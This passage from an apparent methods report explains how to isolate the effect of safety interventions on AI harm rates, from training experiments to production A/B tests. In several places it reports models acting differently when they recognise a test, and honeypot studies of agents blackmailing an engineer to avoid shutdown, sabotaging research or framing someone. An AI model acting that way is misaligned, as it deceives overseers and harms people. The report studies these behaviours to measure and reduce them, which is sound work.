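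According to a system card passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, suppressing recognition increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 showed significantly more written recognition than earlier models and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Since the size of the effect and the behaviours involved vary between models, a reassuring result for version A is not enough to support a claim about version B.

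#### More realistic tests

Evaluators without access to a model's internal activity can try to make the test more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes such changes to Petri, an open-source tool in which one model acts as an auditor and tests another in simulated conversations. Anthropic added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages and prompts a rewrite if they seem implausible. It also revised the auditor's instructions by hand, adding details such as specific names and places.

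These changes were tested on 10 models, with two auditors and three judges. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced recognition by a median of 47.3% in relative terms. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. For most of the models, misbehaviour rates stayed broadly similar.

If models had been misbehaving much less because they recognised the tests, cutting that recognition by about half should have led to more misbehaviour. The result is therefore some evidence that recognition did not have a large effect on these scores. But about half of the recognition remained. Anthropic had also worked from cases where models said they were being tested, and it had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced unspoken recognition.

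The realistic scenarios also placed the opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models never noticed these opportunities, which probably explains why several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Missed opportunities could have reduced misbehaviour enough to cancel out a rise from models recognising the test less often. Counting only the conversations in which a model found the opportunity would not fully solve this, because the models that find it may differ from those that don't. A better design would keep the opportunity equally easy to find in both versions and change only the cues that suggest a test.

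## Experiments that isolate one intervention

To find out how much of the 4.2-point fall came from the new dataset, the developer needs a version it never released, trained with either the new dataset or the longer reinforcement-learning stage, but not both. Several experimental designs can provide one. Each compares two or more arms, which are versions that differ only in the intervention under study. The table lists the designs roughly in order of cost.

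| Design | What differs between the arms | What it identifies | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off test | A filter, system prompt or other part outside the model | The effect of that part on this model | A neutral replacement, such as a harmless prompt of similar length |
| Continued training | Extra training from one saved checkpoint | The effect of adding the intervention last | The same amount of substitute training |
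| Matched runs from an earlier stage | The intervention, at its normal place in training | The effect that remains after all later stages | Identical later stages |
| Ablation | One part missing from the full recipe | What the part adds when everything else is present | A substitute for the missing part |
| Factorial design | Every combination of two or more changes | The effect of each change with and without the others | The same training conditions in every combination |

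### Switching a safeguard on and off

An on-off test of a filter or system prompt needs no retraining, and both arms have the same weights, so chance differences between training runs can't affect the result. For a filter that screens responses, the evaluator can collect the responses once and apply the filter afterwards, which also removes the chance variation between responses. (This doesn't work for longer conversations, where a blocked reply changes what the user writes next.)

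The result applies only to the model tested. Suppose a filter catches 40% of harmful responses from both version A and version B. It would block 48 of A's 120 harmful responses and about 31 of B's 78, lowering the harm rate by 4.8 percentage points on A but only 3.1 on B.

If the safeguard is text that the model reads, the evaluator also needs to know what effect other added text would have had. *Compared to What?* reports that swapping the patient's gender in a set of medical exam questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, while a harmless rewording of one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias. Harm rates are less vulnerable to this problem than counts of changed answers, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Still, a model might become more cautious after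 reading almost any formal instructions. Testing a neutral prompt of similar length would show how much of the effect comes from the content of the safety prompt.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, a safeguard that would suit an on-off test. The summaries are short notes about signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations, and ChatGPT receives them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that covered several conversations, the "safe-response performance" of GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

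These figures don't isolate the effect of the summaries, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully. Performance also improved in tests with a single long conversation, by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Those tests presumably didn't use summaries of earlier conversations, so the training probably had a sizeable effect of its own.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates either. A 52% improvement in safe responses would cut failures by about half if 50% of responses were safe to begin with, but by only 13% if 20% were.

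OpenAI reports comparing the quality of everyday chats with and without summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. The same comparison on the high-risk cases would isolate the effect of the summaries on the newly trained model. Another arm could give the model a summary of something harmless, to check whether any note about the past makes it more cautious. Repeating these tests on the old model would show whether the summaries help without the new training.

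### Reporting results before and after mitigation

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies publish a comparison of this kind for all their safeguards together. It defines a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures, which refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one with safety training, filters or both. With results for both, readers can tell whether a model is unable to help with a dangerous task or is able to but refuses. This matters because attackers can sometimes get past refusals or remove them with further training.

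Bowen and colleagues reviewed six companies' reports on the models of the time and found detailed results from before and after mitigation only in OpenAI's report on o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its mitigations in place. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude for dangerous capabilities but did not report results after mitigation.

The proposed comparison would measure the joint effect of every mitigation, so it couldn't isolate the effect of one dataset or filter. There may also be no pre-mitigation model to test, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse during the same stage. When there isn't one, Bowen and colleagues recommend building a "helpful-only" model. This model needs its own training, so it may differ from the released one in more than its safeguards. They require the helpful-only model to be at least about as capable as the released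 model on uncontroversial tasks, and testing this would reveal some of the unwanted differences.

Outsiders can rarely make the comparison. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions of four leading models, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. This suggests that o1 had better safeguards, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show which safeguard was responsible for the lower compliance.

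### Continuing training from one checkpoint

To test a dataset's effect with the least compute, researchers can take a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights, and continue training two copies of it, one on the new dataset and the other on the same amount of substitute data.

The substitute matters because further training can change a model's harm rate whatever the data are meant to teach. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets with the safety questions left out. In every combination, the model complied with more unsafe requests after training. They then had one of the models answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less, so most of the original increase came from the content or format of the dataset answers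 rather than from the training process itself.

Ideally, the substitute data should differ from the real data only in the feature under study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and a control set with correct answers to the same questions in the same order. For a second topic, financial advice, only the risky answers were publicly available, so the researchers had another model write prudent answers of similar length and tone. This control is slightly weaker because the two sets of answers also come from different writers.

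In reinforcement learning, the substitute can be random rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used a control with random rewards when training a model to reason in Greek. With real rewards, the share of answers that skipped the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the control's share stayed flat, so the extra training steps didn't explain the improvement. The developer of B could test its longer stage by giving a control model the same number of extra steps with uninformative rewards.

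#### Anthropic's experiments on misbehaving agents

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of training experiments at Anthropic meant to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model that can use tools takes harmful actions to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three fictional honeypots, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

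Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct rate was 22%. The researchers generated scenarios that resembled the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses after adding instructions to the system prompt, such as to act transparently and to think carefully about the role of AI agents. They again kept only the transcripts with good behaviour, and removed the added instructions before training. The new responses contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, and training on the best of the new datasets lowered the rate to about 3%.

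The gap between 15% and 3% is better evidence about the effect of the training data than the fall from 22% to 15%. Both trained models started from Sonnet 4 and learned from examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, so the main difference was in how the responses explained that behaviour. The 22% is the rate before this training, so the fall to 15% could be partly due to further training of any kind.

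Filtering could have left the datasets with different numbers of transcripts. The researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, repeated some of the measurements and found similar results. This makes the number of transcripts an unlikely explanation, although transcripts with more reasoning may also be longer. The 3% is the lowest result from several sets of instructions, so chance probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

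Misconduct on the honeypots fell to about 1% when the model was trained on about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) of honeypot transcripts instead of 29 million. But training on honeypots did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement on the honeypots with 3 million tokens of a dataset they call "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on that dataset also did better on an older version of the audit.

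Honeypot training gave a narrow improvement. An experiment can detect that an improvement is narrow only if it includes at least one test that doesn't resemble the training data of any arm.

### Matched runs from an earlier stage

Training a finished model on a dataset shows the dataset's effect when it comes last. In a normal recipe, later training may strengthen or erase this effect. To measure what remains at the end, researchers have to start two arms from the point where the dataset enters, one with it and one without, and then give both the same later stages. This takes more compute because they have to run every later stage at least twice.

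Kutasov and colleagues did this with synthetic documents written by another model. They began with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. They trained one arm on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and then on a set of ordinary chats, and the baseline arm only on the chats. With 14 million tokens of stories, misconduct fell significantly. In a larger experiment, they combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

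A baseline model that skips the documents gets less training in total, so comparing against it can't show whether the stories' content mattered. Training another model on the same number of stories about other subjects would show this. The researchers had partly expected stories about psychological health in particular to help, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs may be enough. Finding out would require comparing models trained on different kinds of story.

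Another experiment tested whether the effect of the constitutional documents would survive reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. The first version had only generic chat training. The second was trained on the documents and then given the same chat training, so the difference between these two versions isolates the effect of the documents. The other two were trained on the documents and then on more specialised chat data, so comparing either with the first version would combine the effects of the documents and the chat data. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the advantage from the documents persisted. The reinforcement learning used only some of Anthropic's harmlessness exercises, whereas a production run includes many other kinds of training.

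### Ablations

An ablation removes one part of a process and keeps the rest. The difficult-advice dataset came from a six-step process in which Claude drafted and rewrote both the users' questions and its own responses. The misconduct rate was 2% without the step that rewrote the questions, which was within the error bars of the full process, and 19% without the step that rewrote the final responses. Kutasov and colleagues call the latter a 19-fold difference from the full process, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full process.

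Without rewritten responses, the dataset hardly improved on the original 22%, which is strong evidence that rewriting them mattered. The result for the questions is harder to interpret, because an ablation measures what a part adds when all the others are present, and better responses may have made up for worse questions. For example, if two filters catch the same 40 harmful responses, removing only one of them changes nothing, even though removing both would let all 40 through.

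Researchers also have to change one thing at a time. Another of Anthropic's experiments added both definitions of unused tools and more varied system prompts to the training exercises. The honeypot results improved faster than with the original exercises. The post summarises this as an effect of "providing tools", but the experiment only shows the combined effect of the two changes. To separate them, the researchers would need an arm with the tool definitions and the original system prompts.

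### From controlled experiments to production models

*Teaching Claude Why* also makes the broader claim that the lessons of these experiments led to most of the changes in safety training between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and that those changes produced a "far safer model". Anthropic measured a 0% rate of agentic misalignment for Opus 4.5.

The experiments show that certain datasets lowered misconduct in Sonnet 4 and similar models. The same methods probably helped Opus 4.5, but the experiments don't show how much, because Anthropic had also made "more prosaic improvements" to its training data, reinforcement-learning environments and rewards. Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.5 with a version trained without the new methods to isolate their contribution.

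OpenAI's work on safe-completions makes it possible to see how far a controlled experiment and a production comparison can diverge. Refusal training teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seems. Safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, introduce as a replacement, rewards the response itself:

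reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a clearly unsafe response receives no reward, however helpful it is. A model can receive a good reward by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous details.

For the controlled experiment, the researchers trained two models similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. The production comparison was between o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also a different architecture, different data and greater general capability. A model judged responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and people rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Dual-use prompts are those where the user's intent is unclear, such as a technical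 question about igniting fireworks.

| Measure | Controlled experiment | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Improved | Up 9 points |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | Up 10 points |
| Safety on 620 biology prompts | About the same | Substantially better |
| Share that people rated safe | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Responses that people rated clearly unsafe | Down 33% | Down 50% |

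On malicious prompts, safety improved only in the production comparison. The controlled experiment found a small decline in safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5's 10-point gain may have come from other changes to the model, or safe-completion training may work better on more capable models, as the researchers suggest. Testing a version of GPT-5 with refusal training would distinguish between these explanations.

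In the human ratings, the experiment's 3-point difference comes from a different pair of models than the 5-point difference between o3 and GPT-5, and that pair had a different starting rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that safe-completions caused 3 of the 5 points. It also tests example responses and rewards together, so its result can't be credited to the reward formula alone.

In a report on joint tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-5's improvement on disallowed content such as hate speech and illicit advice was "driven in part by" safe-completions. This is a reasonable summary, because the controlled experiment found some of its larger gains in those areas and "in part" leaves the size of the contribution open. The summary still assumes that the method had similar effects on GPT-5 and the smaller models.

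By contrast, OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, credits the training method with substantial improvements in safety and helpfulness, but its charts only compare o3 with GPT-5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports improved safety "across both production comparisons" and controlled experiments. That sentence omits that the gain on malicious prompts appeared in only one of the two.

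### Factorial designs and interactions

With two changes, a factorial design trains all four combinations. Suppose that the developer of A and B does this and gets the following harm rates:

| | Without the dataset | With the dataset | Fall due to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stage | 12.0% (A) | 9.0% | 3.0 points |
| Longer stage | 10.0% | 7.8% (B) | 2.2 points |
| Fall due to the longer stage | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | |

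The dataset's effect is 3.0 points with the original stage and 2.2 with the longer one, not 4.2 in either case. The two changes interact, so the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. If their effects added up, B's rate would be 12.0 − 3.0 − 2.0 = 7.0%. The actual rate is 0.8 points higher, perhaps because both changes fix some of the same failures.

Because of this overlap, there is no single way to divide the fall between the two changes. Adding each change to A separately gives effects of 3.0 and 2.0, which total more than the combined fall of 4.2. Removing each from B gives 2.2 and 1.2, which total less. Averaging the two estimates for each change gives 2.6 and 1.6, which do add up to 4.2, but this way of dividing the total is only a convention. The relevant estimate is 2.2 for a developer deciding whether to drop the dataset from B, and 3.0 for one deciding whether to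 add it to a recipe like A's.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the effects. In relative terms, the dataset reduces harmful responses by 25% with the original stage and by 22% with the longer one, so "roughly a quarter fewer" would fairly describe both.

The number of combinations doubles with each added change, so five changes produce 32. In a fractional factorial design, researchers train models with only some of these combinations, chosen to keep the main effects separable, assuming that certain interactions are negligible. This can save a great deal of money, but if the assumption is wrong, researchers will attribute an interaction's effect to one of the changes.

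### Variation between training runs

The interval of 2.5 to 5.9 points for A and B does not include the variation between training runs, which occurs because a random seed determines things such as the order of the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds a separate term for this variation whenever an estimate comes from subtracting one trained model from another.

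Suppose that the harm rates of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per arm, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2² + 2²) = 2.83 points

The 95% interval for a 4.2-point difference is then 4.2 ± 5.5, or −1.3 to 9.7 points. A single pair of runs therefore can't rule out that the intervention did nothing, however many prompts the evaluator uses. With five runs per arm and the same average difference, the interval is 1.3 to 7.1 points. (This uses a multiplier of 2.31 instead of 1.96, because the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from only ten runs.)

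#### Measured variation

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for safety training. The researchers used models with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, pretrained on 25 collections of text with three seeds per collection. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training with two different seeds, which produced 150 models.

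The text collection accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. The last two reflect chance in training, so chance accounted for about half of the variance, although the estimates are rough (the interval for the safety-training seed is 11% to 37%).

These shares are a good reason to start both arms from the same checkpoint. If both kinds of chance variation contributed to the 2-point standard deviation in these proportions, a shared checkpoint would remove the pretraining part and reduce the standard deviation to about 1.2 points. One run per arm would then give an interval of roughly 0.8 to 7.6 points. However, the result might not hold for another checkpoint.

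The pretraining run also strongly influenced which prompts produced failures. Failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, compared with 0.811 between models from different runs on the same text. If A and B come from different pretraining runs, B will therefore respond harmfully to some prompts that A handled safely, and safely to some that A failed, even if the new safety dataset has no effect. Chang and colleagues also found that the prompts that most often made one model fail did so about 7% less often on a model from another run on the same text. A test built from A's failures would therefore slightly favour almost any successor from a new pretraining run.

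Using the same seed for both arms may not solve the problem. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware, the resulting models were barely more alike than models with different seeds.

Fraser and colleagues repeated each of their training runs with five seeds. Where results varied most, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Part of that range comes from randomness in the responses. Their models also complied far more often than A or B, and the spread may be smaller for a model with a low harm rate.

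Kirouane and Petrocheilos found similar variation in accuracy on a Greek reasoning test. After spending several weeks building five new datasets to correct an apparent drop in performance, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimated the standard deviation at 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2 to 28 points. One low score and two nearly equal ones could also mean that training occasionally goes wrong, in which case a standard deviation is a poor summary and a report should list every run.

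The 12-point gap between Anthropic's two honeypot datasets is wider than the range in either study, so chance in training probably doesn't explain all of it. The difference between about 1% and 2% after the question-rewriting ablation could easily be chance.

#### How many runs are enough

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per arm needed to detect a difference Δ with 90% power, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

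*n* ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

They would have needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect and 40 to detect a smaller one, and did not have the resources for either. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes about 5 runs per arm to detect a 4.2-point effect and about 18 to detect the dataset's 2.2-point effect with the longer stage.

Interactions are even harder to detect because they are differences between differences. Detecting the 0.8-point interaction in the factorial example would take over 250 runs for each of the four combinations. Most developers will have to accept some uncertainty about whether the effects of two changes overlap, even if they can estimate the average effect of each.

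### From small models to large ones

Researchers often run many experiments on a small model because they have the resources for at most one on a large model. These experiments can measure an intervention's effect precisely in the small model, but applying the result to the large model requires an assumption that more small-model runs can't test.

Even models of similar size can respond differently to the same intervention. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested five training methods on five models with about five seeds each. One method raised sycophancy by 4.2 points on average, but the standard deviation across models and seeds was 12.0. If the results were roughly normally distributed, sycophancy would have fallen in about a third of the runs. An experiment on one model could therefore have found that the method lowered sycophancy.

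Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, so it is less likely to be specific to one size. Production models are far larger and have more stages of training, so applying the finding to them still requires a long extrapolation. Kutasov and colleagues state that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, although the production models that used them did improve.

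The most useful check is to train a single matched pair at the largest affordable size, after writing down a prediction based on the smaller models. If the dataset cuts harmful responses by about 25% at three small sizes and by a similar amount in the large pair, the developer has reasonable support for using it in the full model. Where possible, the small models should have harm rates similar to the large one's, because a dataset can't produce a 4-point fall in a model that responds harmfully only 1% of the time.

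### When retraining is unaffordable

A full production run may cost too much to repeat even once, but the developer may already have a useful checkpoint. In the running example, B's reinforcement learning lasted longer than A's. If the developer saved a copy of B at the point where A's stage had ended, that copy was trained on the new dataset and had roughly the original amount of reinforcement learning. Testing it would give an estimate for the "dataset only" version without any further training. The estimate would be approximate because many recipes reduce the size of the learning steps towards the end of a stage, and a copy from the middle hasn't gone through that part.

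The developer can also repeat only the late training stage that takes the least compute, starting from the same checkpoint each time. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their dataset experiments by training on example responses, which was faster than reinforcement learning. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. A developer can narrow down the candidates with a faster method before doing one confirming run with the real method.

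Researchers can estimate the variation between runs without repeating every arm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* pools the variation from all the arms that have more than one seed and applies it to those with only one. This assumes that results vary equally between runs in each arm, which is more plausible for arms with similar data and harm rates.

Varying the dose of an intervention is another option when compute is limited. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* trains one model on eleven mixtures of correct and harmful answers, from 0% to 100% harmful. Each larger dose contains all the harmful answers from the smaller ones, so the harmful examples aren't chosen afresh for each mixture. The researchers repeated the training with a new seed at only two doses for this model. A safety developer could similarly replace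 none, a quarter, half or all of the substitute data with the new dataset. If the harm rate falls steadily as the dose rises, chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single pair of runs. The trend could level off or reverse outside the tested range, however.

A randomised test on users can measure the effect of giving them B instead of A, but it doesn't replace experiments that isolate one change, because B contains both changes. If the developer can't produce a version with only one of them, it can claim that switching from A to B lowered the harm rate and name the two changes, without saying which one was responsible.

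## Using data from deployed systems

Once version B is in use, the developer can measure harm in production traffic, the real conversations that a deployed system handles. The evaluator doesn't have to invent these prompts, and most of them don't look like a test. But the evaluator no longer controls which prompts each version receives. If A answered last month's messages and B answers this month's, the users, their topics, the software that detects harmful conversations and the other safeguards around the model may have changed in between. Any of these changes can lower the measured harm rate.

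### How the rate can fall when the model hasn't changed

Suppose a model responds harmfully in 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of hard ones. In a month when 20% of conversations are hard, the overall harm rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the hard share drops to 10% the next month, perhaps because an upsetting news story has faded, the rate becomes:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

That is a fall of about a third, and a developer who released a new version between the two months could easily credit that version with the improvement.

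The evaluator can remove the effect of the mix of conversations by comparing the rates within each category, or by applying each month's category rates to the same mix. Both methods work only if the categories are fine enough. If the conversations in the "hard" category become milder, the rate within that category falls too.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, measures "disempowerment potential", which is a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare and much lower for software development. A growing share of coding traffic would therefore lower the overall rate even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

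The study looked at trends using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones. Disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. High-risk topics became more common, but disempowerment potential also rose within those topics, so the change in topics doesn't explain the whole increase. A change in which users leave ratings might explain some of it.

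The detector causes a different problem when the harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a million messages come from users in a mental health crisis. The detector finds 80 of them, and the model answers 30% of those badly. The table shows what happens if an update to the detector doubles its false-alarm rate, assuming the model answers all the falsely flagged messages well.

| | False-alarm rate of 0.1% | False-alarm rate of 0.2% |
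|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 80 | 80 |
| Other messages flagged | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Bad answers | 24 | 24 |
| Bad answers as a share of flagged messages | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The measured rate falls by nearly half, although the model gives the same answers to the same messages. These numbers are plausible. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, which is also 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable as its tools change.

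Counting bad answers per million messages would avoid this error, since the count is 24 in both columns. But that count depends on the share of real cases the detector finds. If an updated detector found only 40 of the 100, the count would halve to 12. The evaluator should therefore run one fixed detector over stored messages from both months. Estimating how many cases it misses is difficult, because only about 1 in 50,000 unflagged messages is a real case. Labelling messages that the detector almost flagged would be more informative than labelling a simple random sample.

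Other safeguards often change at the same time as the model. Alongside its October 2025 model update, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. A fall in undesired responses in production traffic over that period doesn't show how much the model update contributed.

Harm rates also vary considerably while the same model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. At the median, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes were between models. OpenAI updated system prompts during the deployments, which may explain some of the variation within them. Even so, a modest fall in a harm rate after a release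 is weak evidence that the release caused it.

### Random assignment

The strongest design is to randomly assign users to A or B during the same weeks. News, seasons and detector updates then affect both groups, and the users in the two groups are similar on average.

An A/B test assumes that chance alone decides who gets which version, and that one user's version doesn't affect another user's results. The evaluator can check that the groups have the planned sizes and had similar harm rates before the test. Giving both groups version A for a while is another useful check, since any difference between them beyond chance would reveal a fault in the assignment or the measurement.

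Assigning conversations instead of users provides more units, but the same person may use both versions. Someone whose request B refuses could open a new conversation, get A and succeed, which would make A look worse than it would if everyone had it. Assigning users avoids this, but the analysis then has to treat each user's messages as a group, like variants of one template.

A single conversation may also involve more than one model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT that can switch models for individual messages in a sensitive chat, according to a statement by OpenAI's head of ChatGPT reproduced in Willison (2025). If a router like this is part of the product, the evaluator should compare everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other, regardless of which model wrote each response. Sorting the responses by model would undo the randomisation,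 because the router selects the model based on what the user wrote.

Users also react to the version they get, which changes the later turns of a conversation. Suppose 100 users in each arm make a harmful request. Version A complies at once and then answers four harmful follow-up questions from each user, so all 500 of its responses are harmful. Version B refuses three times and complies on the fourth attempt, after which the user leaves, so 100 of its 400 responses are harmful. The harm rate per response is 100% for A and 25% for B, even though every user in both arms got a harmful answer.

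Counting harmful outcomes per assigned user avoids mixing the model's behaviour with the user's persistence. The evaluator can also compare only the first response to each user's first message in the test, because the user wrote that message before seeing a reply from either version.

Measuring changes in rare harms requires a very large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the rate of 24 bad answers per million messages, an experiment would need about two million messages in each arm, and more if many come from the same users. Smaller trials can answer other questions. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field study in which 45 chatbot users tried a tool that warns people about overconfident, flattering or manipulative responses. Forty-five users may be enough to study whether people notice risks and find the warnings useful. But if none of them had suffered a particular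 harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 1 in 15.

Randomisation doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains how the company missed that a GPT-4o update tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In A/B tests (randomised comparisons), the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but approval is a poor measure of harm when the harm is that the model is too agreeable.

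### Staggered release

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the common practice of a canary release, in which a developer sends a small share of traffic to a new version and compares the results before releasing it more widely. This is a small randomised experiment if chance decides which users get the new version first, but not if the developer starts with employees, paying customers or volunteers.

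If a staggered release isn't randomised, the evaluator has to assume that the order is unrelated to how each group's harm rate would have changed if the group had kept A. This assumption is more plausible if the early and late groups had similar harm rates and trends while both still had A.

The comparison should use groups from the same week. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic can shift during the comparison, so A's average from before the release is a poor baseline. Stopping rules can also bias the result. A developer who withdraws a release after a bad first day but continues after a good one will publish results mostly from releases that had a lucky start.

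### Difference-in-differences

When the groups start at different levels, the evaluator can instead compare how much each group changes. For example, if a developer releases B in one country and keeps A in another, the evaluator can compare the change in each country.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that switched to B | 2.8% | 1.7% | −1.1 points |
| Country that kept A | 2.4% | 1.8% | −0.6 points |

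The estimated effect of B is −1.1 − (−0.6) = −0.5 points, less than half the size of the before-and-after estimate of −1.1 points.

This method, difference-in-differences, assumes parallel trends, meaning that both countries' rates would have changed by the same amount if neither had switched. The estimate depends on whether that change is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. In the country that kept A, the rate fell by 25% in relative terms. If the other country's rate would also have fallen by 25% without B, it would have been 2.1%, and the effect of B is −0.4 percentage points.

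Nobody can observe what would have happened without B, but the evaluator can check whether the two rates moved together for several months before the release. A longer period gives a better check. The evaluator can also repeat the calculation with an invented release date and should find no effect. Neither check would catch a local event that coincided with the release, such as a school holiday in one of the countries.

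The petition website Change.org released an AI writing tool region by region, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the staggered release to study the tool's effects. Australia served as the control because its earlier trends were similar enough to those in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. The main analysis covered 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before the tool's release and the 11 weeks after. The petitions' wording changed significantly, but their outcomes did not improve. A developer could test a safeguard in the same way.

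The "before" period needs to be free of the intervention, which is easy to get wrong. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, affected activity on Reddit. The main analysis treats the international expansion in August 2024 as the start of the intervention, but American users had had the feature since May. Moving the start to May lowered the estimated rise in daily comments from 12.0% to 10.1%. The conclusion stayed the same, but it might have changed if the effect had been small. Safety teams could have the same problem if they quietly test a filter on some users before its official launch.

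### Interrupted time series

If everyone switches to B on the same day, no control group remains. An interrupted time series uses the earlier trend as the comparison instead. The evaluator fits a line to the harm rate before the release, extends it past the release date, and checks whether the observed rate jumps or changes slope at that date.

Examining the weekly time series is better than comparing averages before and after a release. Suppose the weekly rate falls steadily by 0.1 points a week, from 3.3% to 1.4% over 20 weeks, and B is released halfway through. The average falls a full point, from 2.85% before the release to 1.85% after. But the time series shows that the rate fell at the same pace before and after the release, so there is no sign that B had any effect.

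The evaluator is assuming that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the release, so they need a log of every change to the product, including the detector. They can also look for similar jumps on other dates, and for a jump in some other harm that B wasn't meant to affect. The variation that Williams and colleagues found suggests that jumps of the same size might occur in ordinary weeks. If they do, the jump at the release is weak evidence that B had an effect.

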